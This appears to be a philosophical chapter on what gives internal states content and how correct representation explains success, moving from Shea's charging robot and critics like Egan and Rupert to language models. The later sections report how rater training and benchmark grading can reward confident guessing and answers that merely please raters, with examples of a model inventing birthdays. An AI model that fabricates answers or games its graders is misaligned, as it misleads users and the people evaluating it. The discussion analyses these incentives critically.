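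### Doing without truth, but not without content

Kitcher and Gamester argue that truth is a substantial property. This conclusion is easy to confuse with the claim that we need contents about the world to explain success. A defender of broad content needs only the second claim, which a deflationist can accept while rejecting the first.

Horwich's paraphrase shows why. We deleted the lines containing the word "true", but we left line 2, which states what Ophelia believes. Her belief matches the facts because the same words can both give its content, as in line 2, and describe Elsinore, as in line 8.

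They have to be about the same path, too. Suppose Ophelia has an internal duplicate in a distant copy of Elsinore. Their beliefs have the same narrow content, but the duplicate's walk depends on a different path, so narrow content alone can't determine which path has to lead to a brook. The content in line 2 is therefore broad. An individualist could say instead that both women have the same map in their heads and that it fits the paths around each of them. That would cover both women at once, but he would then have to explain "fits", which is a relation between the map and its surroundings.

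For a single trip, we could do without content as well. We could replace line 2 with "Ophelia is in brain state N" and change line 3 to say that someone in this state who wants to reach the brook will follow the path past the willows. Line 4 would still follow, and so would line 9, with line 8 as a premise. This is the factorised explanation again, and nothing in the debate about truth shows that it is wrong.

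But we can't make the same change in Wrenn's law. If we replace "S's belief that p" with "brain state N", we can't tell from the description of the state which fact about Elsinore should go with it. We would need a table that paired each of Ophelia's states with the arrangement of Elsinore in which acting on that state would succeed. A table of correlations like the one that gave a 95% success rate at reaching for the cup wouldn't be enough, because we also need to cover her mistakes. When she is wrong about the graveyard, her state may never have occurred with the graveyard where she believes it is. The table would still have to specify where the graveyard would need to be for her to find it, and a table that does this for all her states, including new ones, is a table of their truth conditions.

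The deflationist must therefore explain what gives beliefs their contents. Whitcomb, following Field, thinks this is the real problem behind Kitcher's argument. The map explains why Ophelia believes that the path leads to the brook, but we can also ask what makes her state a belief about that path and that brook and not about something else. Whitcomb thinks that a deflationist who appeals to the right causal relations here has accepted correspondence truth conditions "in fact if not in name".

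Field had made a similar complaint about reference. A list of what each name refers to explains reference no better than a list of the chemical elements and their valences explains valence, and chemists weren't satisfied until they could trace valence to the structure of atoms. A deflationist can reply that truth is different, because we don't need it to explain anything. That reply is much harder to make about content, because every explanation on the deflationist's own list includes a line about what Ophelia believes.

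## A robot that returns to its charger: Shea on correct representation and success

If we explain Ophelia's successes partly by what she believes, we still need to know what makes a state inside her a belief about one path and not another. Shea answers a similar question for simpler states, such as those in the parts of the brain that guide reaching. He sets aside beliefs and conscious states because they may get their contents in some other way. He illustrates his theory with an imaginary robot that moves back and forth along a line.

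### From position 4 to position 10

The robot has four internal states, and each can be at a higher or lower level:

- r rises with the robot's distance from the left-hand end of the line.
- t stays at one level, which matches the location of a power source.
- δ is the difference between them, t − r.
- a depends on δ and sets the speed and direction of the wheels.

Suppose the power source is at position 10 and the robot is at position 4. Then t is 10, r is 4 and δ is 6, so the wheels drive the robot to the right. As it moves, r rises and δ shrinks. When the robot reaches position 10, δ is zero, so the wheels stop and the robot recharges. If someone pushes it to position 13, δ becomes −3, and the wheels turn the other way and bring it back.

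Each level causes the next, as the water levels do in Moniac, so nothing inside the robot has to read or understand these states.

### Why arriving counts as a success

Shea thinks the robot's arrival at its charger counts as a success, unlike a stone's stopping after it rolls downhill, because the arrival is both robust and stabilised.

Shea calls an outcome robust if a system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and in a range of relevant external conditions. For example, if an experimenter moves a target while the eyes of a person reaching for it are jumping from one point to another, she doesn't notice, but her hand adjusts and still lands on the target. The robot's arrival is robust too, since it reaches position 10 from many starting points and after being pushed. If a constantly shaking ball reached the bottom of a rough crater, Shea wouldn't count this as robust,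 even if it could get there from many starting points, because it would shake in the same way whatever happened to it.

An outcome is stabilised if having produced it in the past helps explain why the system produces it now. Natural selection can stabilise an outcome, as it did the bees' flights to nectar. Learning from feedback can do so within a single lifetime, and the training of an artificial network seems to be similar. Finding food can also be stabilised just because it keeps an animal alive to find food again. Shea lists these three processes because a more general definition would cover too much. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that something has the function of doing whatever explains why it is there. On that definition, a leaking gas hose could have the function of leaking, if the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to repair it.

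Shea says reaching position 10 is stabilised because recharging there has kept the robot going. Strictly, this doesn't fit his own definition, which allows survival to stabilise an outcome only in organisms. But he also describes a version that learns. Its t changes at random until the robot happens to stop at the power source, and the recharge then fixes t at its current level. The robot now goes to position 10 because going there led to a recharge, which does fit the definition.

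A task function is a robust outcome that is either stabilised or deliberately designed. Shea allows design because engineers can build machines that produce an outcome robustly without any history of doing so. However, a designed function depends on what the engineer intended, so it can't help explain where content comes from in the first place.

Robust outcomes and stabilised ones tend to be the same, and Shea thinks this is because the processes that stabilise an outcome also make it more robust. For example, mountain chickadees hide food and can find it again from different directions and in different conditions. Finding it has kept each bird alive, rewarded its learning and helped its ancestors to reproduce. These processes also favour birds that can find their food in more situations.

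### Relations that the robot can use

The robot reaches its charger by using what Shea calls exploitable relations, which are relations between a system's internal states and its surroundings that the system can use to perform a task. The simplest is correlation, which Shea had already required of the bees' dances.

The correlation also has to hold for a single reason across all the cases where the system relies on it. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of bacteria that make people ill. Someone who learns this from bad meat might then avoid leaves of the same shade. If the shade in leaves happens to be a sign of a poison the plant makes, she will be right about the leaves, but only by luck, because what she learned about meat gave her no reason to expect the poison.

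The robot needs only correlations, but structural correspondence is another exploitable relation. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus are active when the rat is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate each other. Because this pattern mirrors which places are close together, the rat can use it to work out a short route.

On Shea's theory, r represents the robot's position because the correlation between r and position helps explain how the robot reaches its charger. For the same reason, t represents where the charger is and δ represents how far away it is. Shea starts from a task function and looks for the relations that explain how the system performs it.

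### A reading that is three too high

Now suppose that a fault makes r three higher than it should be:

| Robot's position | r when it is accurate | δ when r is accurate | r with the fault | δ with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 13 | −3 |

The wheels stop when δ is zero. With the robot at position x, this happens when

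10 − (x + 3) = 0,

so the robot stops at position 7 and doesn't recharge. If it starts at position 13, it rolls back past the charger and stops at 7 again.

Shea thinks this pattern is characteristic of explanations that mention content. The robot reached its charger before because r represented its position correctly, and it fails now because r misrepresents its position. The size of the error also explains why it stops three places to the left of the charger.

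The error spreads to the states that depend on r. When the robot is at position 7, r represents it as being at 10, so δ represents the charger as no distance away when it is three places away, and a is at the level that stops the wheels. But t doesn't depend on r, so it still represents the charger's location correctly.

Suppose instead that r is accurate but a fault in the subtraction makes δ three too low. The robot again stops at position 7, but this time r is correctly 7. The fault in δ affects where the robot goes, and so what r has to represent, but it doesn't make r wrong. We could tell the two faults apart if r also controlled a lamp meant to come on at position 5. The fault in r would make the lamp come on at position 2, whereas the fault in δ wouldn't affect it.

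Shea's own example is a visual system that uses the colour and movement of small patches to work out how whole surfaces are moving. A mistake about a patch's colour is likely to cause one about the surface's movement, but a mistake that first arises about the surface won't cause one about the patch, as long as later stages send no signals back to earlier ones. He argues that we can expect mistakes to spread in this way if contents belong to separate states inside the system, but not if they are only a convenient summary of its behaviour as a whole.

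An individualist can predict which states will change by looking at the wiring, which connects r to δ but not δ to r. But to know which of the changed states are mistaken, we also have to know how their levels should match the robot's surroundings.

Two errors can also cancel out, as they did when the woman at the keypad misremembered her code and then mistyped it. If r and t were both three too high, δ would still be zero at position 10, and the robot would recharge despite two misrepresentations.

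### What a description without content leaves out

We can also give a factorised explanation of the robot's failure. A fault made r equal 10 at position 7. This made δ zero and stopped the wheels, but the charger was at position 10.

Like Peacocke, Shea explains success that involves the surroundings by appealing to relations with those surroundings. On his view, the physical level of each internal state causes what happens next, and the state's relation to the surroundings makes this the right thing to happen. The robot subtracts r from t, but a device that works out a bank balance could perform the same subtraction. The subtraction is a way of getting to a charger only because t matches the charger's location and r matches the robot's.

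Shea doesn't think adding contents always improves an explanation. When someone fires a rifle, her finger moves the trigger, the trigger moves the firing pin, the pin ignites the charge and the bullet flies out. Saying that the pin's movement represents the movement of her finger would only relabel one step in the chain.

Contents add more to an explanation when many different chains of events lead to the same result, which Shea calls "bridging". Suppose that the robot has two ways of finding its position, one that counts turns of the wheels and one that times an echo from a wall. It might start from any of ten positions, 0 to 9, and use either method, so there are twenty different chains of events between its sensors and its wheels. A factorised explanation has to describe each chain separately. The explanation "It reached the charger because it represented its position correctly" covers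 all twenty, and would still apply if an engineer added a third sensor.

The same thing can happen at the other end of the chain. Shea compares watching a rat's limbs, without seeing where the rat is going, to watching a teenager's thumbs as he plays a game on his phone. The thumbs seem to move at random until we see the screen. The pattern is in what happens to the character in the game, and many different thumb movements can produce it.

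Shea also thinks that knowing a system has content helps us predict its other features. Robust outcomes, stabilising processes and exploitable relations often occur together, so we can expect a system that has them to have other features psychologists study, such as good ways of weighing one source of information against another.

Shea admits that content adds very little in the case of the robot, because its behaviour isn't very robust. He says the same of a thermostat with two sensors, one for sunlight and one for heat, that controls both a radiator and an air vent. On his theory, this thermostat has states with content, whereas Burge thought that the states of a simple thermostat represent nothing.

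The neuroscientist John Krakauer objected that systems as simple as some of those Shea discusses don't have real representations. In his reply, Shea distinguishes whether a system has representations from whether we need to mention them. We can explain why there are more dark moths in a dark forest by saying that birds eat the pale ones, without mentioning natural selection, but natural selection is still happening. The distinction is reasonable, but it means that showing a system has content, in Shea's sense, doesn't show that content is the best explanation of its success.

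### Egan's reply: the same patterns without content

Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, agrees with Shea about most of this. She accepts that the internal states are real and that a purely factorised explanation would miss the patterns he describes. But she thinks we can state these patterns without mentioning content, by saying that r correlates with the robot's position, whichever sensor the robot uses, and that this is why it so often reaches its charger. For her, saying that r represents the position is useful "shorthand" for facts of this kind, but adds nothing essential.

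Shea had anticipated two versions of this objection. One critic might appeal separately to correlation, robustness and history. Shea thinks these explanations would be too complicated and would miss the fact that the three tend to occur together. Another critic might accept that they occur together but refuse to call the combination "representation". Shea replies that this critic has conceded everything he needs and is only disputing a word. Egan thinks the dispute is about more than a word, because if the combination explains success and failure by itself, scientists don't need content to explain them.

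She also argues that Shea can't say which content a state has without relying on what theorists happen to prefer. Shea mentions that if light falls on the robot's line from one end, r will correlate with brightness as well as with position. Suppose that the robot finds its position by measuring the light, and that someone turns the lamp down until position 7 is as dim as position 10 used to be. The robot will stop at 7, and we could explain this in two ways:

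- r represented the robot's position, and was wrong.
- r represented the brightness, and was right, but brightness no longer matched position as it used to.

Shea prefers the explanation in terms of position. The correlation with position directly explains how the robot used to recharge, while the correlation with brightness explains it only if we add that brightness correlated with position. He therefore calls the role of the position correlation "unmediated". Egan replies that the correlations are equally objective and that the robot relied equally on both. We may like explanations that need fewer extra facts, but she thinks our preferences can't decide what a state represents in a theory meant to find content in nature.

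Egan takes the same view of the brain cells that make a toad snap at prey. Neander says they represent a moving, wormlike thing, but Egan thinks this is only a convenient way to describe what the cells respond to.

Shea replies that facts about what explains what are objective, and that every science relies on them. He also accepts that some contents are indeterminate. For example, t might represent the location of a power source or of something worth reaching, and nothing in the robot's history distinguishes the two.

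Egan is right that the choice of content depends on what we are asking. If we want to know what r responds to, brightness is a good answer. But if we want to know why the robot recharges, position matters in a way that brightness doesn't. The robot would recharge at position 10 in complete darkness, and it wouldn't recharge anywhere else, even if the brightness matched exactly. Although we choose the question, its answer depends on how the charger works, not on our preferences.

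This doesn't show that content is more than shorthand. As with the hidden mirror and the cup, Egan can describe the mistake in terms of a state's usual cause, by saying that r was at the level that used to occur at position 10, although the robot was at position 7. But this description includes where the robot was and what r used to correlate with, so it doesn't support explaining the failure by internal facts alone.

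### Rupert's doubts about success

Robert Rupert objects that Shea misunderstands what cognitive science explains. In *Content without Function* (Rupert, 2021), he argues that the main aim of cognitive science is to explain why people's behaviour departs from the null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unrelated, rather than to explain success and failure. For example, if someone reads a page of text and then writes answers to questions about it, the null hypothesis is that her answers are unrelated to the page. In fact they are strongly related, and cognitive scientists try to find the processes that produce this relation. Her parents may regard her answers as a success or a failure, but Rupert thinks the science doesn't depend on this. Similarly, meteorologists don't explain hurricanes as failures, even though hurricanes are bad.

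Rupert adds many cases in which it seems odd to talk of success. People throw a broken can-opener across the room in frustration, or refuse to eat fudge because it is shaped like faeces. When asked to name furniture, people are more likely to say "lamp" if the word "stamp" is first flashed too briefly for them to notice. Psychologists also want to know why one patient believes that he is dead while another believes that he is enormously important. Rupert expects explanations of such behaviour to mention representations.

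Defining successful behaviour as behaviour that achieves a person's goals wouldn't help Shea explain where content comes from, because those goals already have contents. He could appeal to biological needs instead, but Rupert doubts that the need for food and shelter has any direct connection to the doodles on his notebook cover.

Shea replies that calling behaviour successful doesn't mean approving of it. Catching a child who falls from a climbing frame and stabbing someone in the heart can both be successes. He agrees that cognitive scientists explain many things besides success, but says he was asking only which behaviour correct representation can explain as a success. He takes this to be a question for theorists, and doesn't think scientists have the last word on it. He also thinks some of Rupert's cases fit his view. Patients with delusions have trouble in their lives partly because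 they misrepresent the world. Priming experiments like the one with "stamp" and "lamp" depend on the vehicles of content, not on the contents.

Rupert suggests looking for statistical relations instead. For example, we might ask how closely the activity of a state in a person's brain has correlated with the presence of her friend Pat, and whether this helps predict how likely she is to greet Pat the next time they meet. Shea answers that scientists look for such relations everywhere, so finding one doesn't show what is special about representation.

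The faulty robot shows another limit of this approach. Suppose that someone moves the charger from position 10 to 12 and then to 15, and that t matches the new location each time. Because r is three too high, the robot stops at 7, 9 and 12. Its stopping point is perfectly correlated with the charger's location, as a working robot's would be, so both robots depart equally from the null hypothesis even though only the working one recharges.

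Rupert could treat recharging as one more outcome to measure, since he allows that scientists may study the difference between any two kinds of outcome. He would then be explaining the same difference as Shea without calling it success. His examples show that content probably has other uses in psychology, and that a theory based only on success may not cover all of them, but not that content is useless for explaining success when it occurs.

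### An earthquake in the workshop

Stabilised outcomes have a history, so Shea's theory has a strange consequence for things without one. He imagines an earthquake in an engineer's workshop that happens to throw together a robot exactly like the one we have been discussing. It too moves along a line and stops at position 10. Then a random event changes t from 10 to 7, and from then on the robot stops at position 7.

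We might say that the robot is now failing to reach position 10 because t misrepresents its target, or that it is successfully reaching its new target. Shea thinks that nothing about the robot so far makes one description better than the other. But suppose there is a power source at position 10, and the robot recharged there a few times before t changed. Recharging then helps to explain why the robot is still around and still disposed to go to position 10. When it stops at 7, it has failed, and we can explain the failure by misrepresentation.

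Shea describes a similar case in which lightning creates two macaques by chance in a swamp. One reaches for any grape it sees, grasps it and eats it. The other reaches just as reliably to a point 15 degrees to the right of the grape. Shea holds that at the moment of creation neither is getting anything right or wrong. After a while, though, grasping grapes has fed the first macaque and rewarded its way of reaching, while the second has gained nothing from its way of reaching. Grasping grapes has therefore become a task function for the first macaque, and its grasps count as successes.

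These stories are versions of a well-known objection to theories that base content on evolution. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning in a swamp had produced an exact physical copy of him, now known as Swampman. Swampman seems able to think, but standard teleosemantics implies that he, like the swarm of bees without ancestors, has no states with content. Some defenders reply that it doesn't matter what their theory implies about a creature that doesn't exist. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that this doesn't answer the objection.

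Shea can accept more of the objection than defenders of standard teleosemantics can. He says their view implies that a creature with no evolutionary history would have no contents, even after a long life of learning. On his theory, the creature starts to acquire contents as soon as it learns from feedback or keeps itself alive. He also doesn't claim that Swampman would have no thoughts, since his theory isn't about conscious thoughts or beliefs.

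Shea requires a history because, without one, whatever a simple system robustly does would count as success. He imagines a robot that catches moving objects and another that always lets them bounce off the edge of its hand. If a small change inside the catcher makes it behave like the other robot, we want to say that something has gone wrong. But if only its present dispositions mattered, it would now be succeeding at something else. By the same standard, a guided missile that misrepresented its own location and always landed a kilometre north of its target would count as working perfectly.

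### Are present benefits enough?

This is a good argument against relying only on what a system is disposed to do. It is weaker against someone who says that behaviour succeeds when it benefits the system now. Before either macaque has any history, the one that grasps the grape gets food on its first reach, while the one that reaches to the right gets nothing.

Several philosophers have tried to explain representation without appealing to history. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* describes theories that base representation on biological functions but don't base those functions on past selection. Rosa Cao points out that psychologists and neuroscientists freely attribute representations without mentioning evolutionary history, and proposes an account of function that depends only on the present. A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that Swampman's thoughts have meaning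 because we can make good sense of them as aiming to match the world, much as we make sense of a chess grandmaster's moves by her desire to win.

Shea discusses a proposal by the philosopher Paul Griffiths, who bases functions on contributions to future reproduction, and raises two objections to accounts of this kind. The first is that almost any behaviour would help in some circumstances. The cartoon character Mr Magoo keeps blundering into danger, but lucky accidents always save him. Unless we use the past to decide which circumstances count, too many outcomes will be functions. The second is that a future benefit can't explain why a system behaves as it does now. A past benefit can, because the system may have survived or learned the behaviour as a result of it.

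The objection about circumstances isn't convincing for the macaques, because we don't need a series of accidents to see how grapes will feed a macaque where it actually is. The objection does apply to less obvious cases, such as a habit that helps in one season and harms in the next. In those cases, someone who appeals to present benefits would have to say how far ahead to look.

The objection about explanation is right if we want to know why a system has a certain disposition. But the macaque's history doesn't help explain why it got the grape, just as the history of tusks doesn't help explain how an elephant digs today. The macaque got the first grape, like the tenth, because its brain states matched the grape's location and guided its hand there.

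In *Robustness, exploitable relations and history*, Sánchez distinguishes two challenges for a theory like Shea's. It has to say why a state has the content it has, and what talk of representation helps to explain. History does more to answer the first challenge, because it determines what counts as success, and so which relations between the macaque's states and its surroundings matter.

History does allow us to recognise some successes as lucky. Suppose someone takes the robot whose r is three too high, with t still at 10, and puts it on another line where the charger happens to be at position 7. It stops at 7 and recharges. If only present benefits mattered, this would be an ordinary success. Shea can say that r and t were both wrong, since they represented the robot and the charger as being at position 10, and that the errors happened to cancel out. If the robot learns from recharging,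 its new history will presumably make the same readings correct after enough recharges. But the robot will have recharged just as reliably on its first day there as on any later one.

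## A language model that answers "Warsaw": the token and the correct answer

The robot's history determined which of its stops counted as successes. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also has a history, because its developers trained it. But it produces only text, and what would make a piece of text a success is less obvious. When a model answers a question, we can ask both why it produced those words and why the answer is correct.

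### From a prompt to a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of "statistical relationship", which might become the three tokens "stat", "istical" and "relationship". The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers, which update each list in the light of the others. The last layer gives every token in the model's vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

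P(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …).

A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Poland?" and only three tokens score high enough to matter: "Warsaw" with 9, "Kraków" with 5 and "The" with 4. Their probabilities are then about 97.6%, 1.8% and 0.7%. To explain why the model produced "Warsaw", we would mention the prompt, the random draw and the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusted and that the layers use in their calculations), but we wouldn't need to mention Poland itself.

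### The capital moves

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Hardly anyone hears about it at first, and nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The explanation of why it produces that token hasn't changed, because the scores and probabilities are the same. But the answer is now wrong. With the figures above, the model's accuracy would fall from about 98% to about 2%, since it would be right only when the draw picked "Kraków".

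Capitals sometimes move without much publicity. In January 2019, Burundi's parliament voted to make Gitega the political capital in place of Bujumbura. A model whose training text ended before then would very probably still answer "Bujumbura" unless it could look the answer up.

The model is in the same position as the woman at the keypad after the secret change of code. People who wrote about Poland had kept its answer accurate, just as the weekly emails had kept her memory accurate. If Kraków had been the capital all along, they would have written that, and training on their text would have produced a model that answered "Kraków". This connection between the facts and the model's answers explains why the model was usually right about capitals. The connection ended when training ended, but this caused no errors until a capital moved.

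In the explanation so far, we haven't claimed that anything inside the model represents Poland, but we have assumed that "Warsaw" is an answer, which can be right or wrong. An answer has to mean something to be correct, whereas a hand can reach a cup without meaning anything. Content is therefore already part of what we are trying to explain, as it is with accurate perception.

However, Williams points out that "Warsaw" could count as a success even after the move if we describe the model's task differently. If the task is to predict the next token, "Warsaw" is still the best answer and "Kraków" would be a mistake, because most people still write "Warsaw". Once the news had spread and people's writing had changed, the unchanged model would start to fail at prediction too. So success at prediction also depends on the model's surroundings, but on what people write rather than where the Polish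 government sits. An individualist therefore can't avoid outside facts by calling the model a text predictor.

### What the training selected

To decide between these descriptions, Williams adopts Shea's approach and looks at the process that stabilised the model's behaviour. For most language models this process had at least two stages.

In pre-training, the model receives part of a text from a huge collection and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. An algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. True statements are often probable, but their truth itself does not affect the weights. If a passage is written in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, the training will favour the wrong capital. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text.

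Developers then train many models on human ratings. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers use these comparisons to train a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. The second network's scores then guide further changes to the language model. Developers may ask the raters to judge how honest the answers are, as well as how helpful and harmless. If a rater marks down "The capital of Poland is Paris" because it is false, its falsity helps cause the change in the weights. Williams therefore thinks that models trained this way can have the task of giving true answers. By this standard, "Warsaw" was wrong as soon as the capital moved, even if no user noticed.

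In principle, a model that was only pre-trained could end up with exactly the same weights as one that was also trained on ratings. Both would answer "Warsaw" with the same probability, but on this view, oddly, only the model trained on ratings would have failed at its task after the move. Shea already accepts something similar about the robot that an earthquake assembled by chance, which had no task until it had a history.

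### Raters who haven't heard the news

Raters can only reward answers that seem true to them. If the developers had collected the ratings in the week after the move, the raters would have preferred "Warsaw" to "Kraków", and the training would have strengthened a false answer. Perhaps the training selects answers that agree with what raters believe. By that standard, the model would still be succeeding when it said "Warsaw".

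Shea's reasoning about the robot makes this harder to dismiss. He chose position over brightness as the content of the robot's state because position explained the recharging more directly. The rater's approval directly explains why a model earns a reward, while the truth of the answer explains it only because raters tend to know which city is the capital. If we always preferred the more direct explanation, we would have to say that the model's task was to please the raters.

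Williams could appeal to design instead. Developers who ask for honest answers want true ones, and would consider the model defective if it repeated an error that all their raters shared. Shea warns that designed functions can't explain where content first comes from, but that matters less here because we only want to know what counts as success for the developers' model. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, also apply Shea's view to language models, and conclude that the models' lack of an evolutionary history need not count against them.

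The model's design is a better reason than the ratings for treating truth as the standard. But the standard then depends on what the developers intended, whereas Williams had hoped to find it in the effects of training.

The effects of training on ratings also don't show whether the training selects for truth or for agreement with raters. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite earlier research in which such training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. These falsehoods appear often in text, but a careful rater can recognise them, so we would expect the same result in either case. To tell the two apart, we need to look at errors that raters can't spot.

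Kalai and colleagues describe something close to this in the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. In four of the ten they examined, another language model grades the answers and may occasionally give marks to a confident wrong one. Under the marking scheme of one of these, WildBench, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing invented facts. These are tests rather than training methods, but developers try to make their models do well on them. An imperfect grader will sometimes reward an answer for looking right, whatever the developers intend.

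### Checked answers and guesses

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check. For example, they might reward the model when it gets the known result of a calculation or when its code passes a set of tests. No person has to find the answer convincing, and as long as the known result is right and the tests are good, the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. Truth therefore affects the weights more directly than it does through ratings.

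But someone has to write down the correct answers. If Poland changes its capital, a list that gives Warsaw will go out of date at the same moment as the model. A list of sums won't go out of date, so checking selects most strongly for truth in subjects such as arithmetic, where changes in the surroundings matter least.

Models invent many facts, which might seem to rule out truth as the standard of their success. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

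Part of their explanation concerns pre-training. They prove that a model would make mistakes even if its training text contained none, because producing only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. Their proof turns the model into a classifier, which counts a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They imagine testing the classifier on a mixture of true and false statements, half of each. Leaving out two correction terms that are often small, they show that

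rate of false statements produced ≥ 2 × rate of misclassified statements.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about Einstein's birthday, which the text mentions many times.

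The rest of their explanation concerns what happens afterwards. Nine of the ten benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for 1,000 birthdays it has no information about will score about 2.7 points on average if it guesses at random, and zero if it always answers "I don't know". A developer who wants a high score will therefore prefer a model that guesses.

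Kalai and colleagues suggest that each question should state a level of confidence, t, and that a wrong answer should lose t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is greater than zero only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, each mistake costs nine points, and the model that guessed all 1,000 birthdays would finish with about −8,970.

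Training can also make a model's confidence less informative. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training, but less so after reinforcement learning, the stage in which rewards guide changes to the weights. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the same research, Vempala blames training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), GPT-5 invents significantly fewer facts than earlier models but still invents some.

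Truth may still be the standard, since a process that rewards true answers and treats false ones no worse than silence will favour guessing, as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers does. But correct answers can need different explanations. A model that guesses an obscure birthday correctly is lucky, like the stranger who guessed the door code. It gets Einstein's birthday right because many people wrote the date down correctly and training made its answer match what they wrote. The steps from prompt to token can be of the same kind in both cases.

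### An octopus on the telegraph line

Many philosophers and linguists doubt that a system trained only on text can represent anything beyond text. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument for this view in 2020. In their story, which Williams retells, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and talk by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus finds the undersea cable and listens in. It doesn't understand English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the speakers, much as the other would have. When the speaker sends a message about coconuts, the octopus sends back a suitable reply. But it has never come across a coconut, and nothing seems to connect the signals with coconuts rather than with something else.

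Williams replies that the story is most convincing if we assume that a system can represent a thing only through causal or informational contact with it. A structural correspondence might also make representation possible. For example, relations among a model's internal states might mirror the relations between countries and their capitals. Williams thinks that if the model gave true answers because of this match, its states could represent real places, even though all its inputs and outputs were text. Finding out whether any model works like this requires experiments on its internal states.

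The octopus may also have more contact with the world than the story suggests. A reviewer of Williams's article proposed that a model's states might correlate with words, which correlate with things. Williams doubts this, because people often talk about things that are absent, past or imaginary. He is right that someone's use of the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. But "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" can be a good sign of where Poland's capital is, even if the writer is in Brazil, because the whole sentence can depend on the facts, as sentences in reference books usually do.

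Even so, correlation doesn't settle the content here, just as it didn't with the bees' dance and the robot. The state that leads a model to output "Warsaw" correlates with the location of Poland's capital, with what writers believe about it, and with the tokens they typed. Landau and Keren argue that we have to ask what the state does within the system, including how it contributes to success and failure.

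Which correlation best explains the model's success therefore depends on its task. The correlation with tokens explains success most directly if the task is to produce probable text, but if the task is to give true answers, the correlation with the capital itself is at least a serious candidate. Williams adds that the task alone doesn't determine what the internal states represent. To continue a text in the voice of someone who is bad at geography, a pre-trained model might start from the real capital and then change the answer to a likely mistake. It would then represent a fact about the world even though its task is to predict text.

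### Is "Warsaw" an answer at all?

Bender and Koller's story, as Williams uses it, raises a doubt about a model's internal states. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words a model produces have no meaning either. If so, "Warsaw" was not a correct answer even before the capital moved.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye start from the fact that most words could mean several things. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still call her statement false, because she meant the animal. They conclude that a speaker's intentions help determine what her words mean, and go on to argue that no word means anything without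 some such intention.

They also argue that language models have no such intentions. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and a model gives "bat" the same numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. The same type of network can process data about proteins or brain scans, and they think nothing in the network marks its input as language. Without intentions, the model's "Warsaw" would mean no more than a sentence-shaped trail that an ant accidentally left in the sand.

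The argument about the numbers isn't very strong. A model starts with the same list of numbers for "bat" every time, but its layers then change the list to fit the surrounding words, so the list ends up different in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket. This shows that the model can treat the two meanings differently, though it doesn't prove that the model intends anything.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen (2024) defend the opposite view, using ideas from the tradition of Putnam and Burge. In an example adapted from theirs, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She knows nothing else about him. When she repeats this to her teacher, her claim is false, because Gödel proved it. But her claim is still about Peano, because she got his name from people who used it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model can refer to Peano in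 the same way. Its training text consists of words that people had already used with particular meanings, and they think this history is enough for the model's words to refer.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that Lucy can refer to Peano without knowing anything true about him, but they think she must intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, who said that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and decided to give it to his pet aardvark, he wouldn't be referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very undemanding, and that they see no clear argument that a model couldn't have it. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects to a different part of Mandelkern and Linzen's position, denying that the history of a word generally determines what it refers to.

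Kripke's example shows that someone can stop using a name in the usual way by deciding to use it differently, but it doesn't clearly show that continuing the usual use requires a separate intention. A model that outputs "Napoleon" in a paragraph about Waterloo hasn't given the name to an aardvark. Still, Hattiangadi and Schoubye can fairly ask what makes the model's output a use of the name rather than a string of letters that looks like one.

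We don't have to settle this to explain why the model's answers used to be good and no longer are. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn things from language models. They say we give the outputs an "ersatz" meaning by reading them as if a competent speaker had written them. Someone who read "Warsaw" this way would have formed a true belief about Poland before the move and a false one afterwards. On their view, the broad content belongs to the reader's belief and not to the model's output. But to explain why people who consult the model so often end up with true beliefs, we would still have to mention the writers whose text kept the model in line with the facts.

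### Can users decide what is correct?

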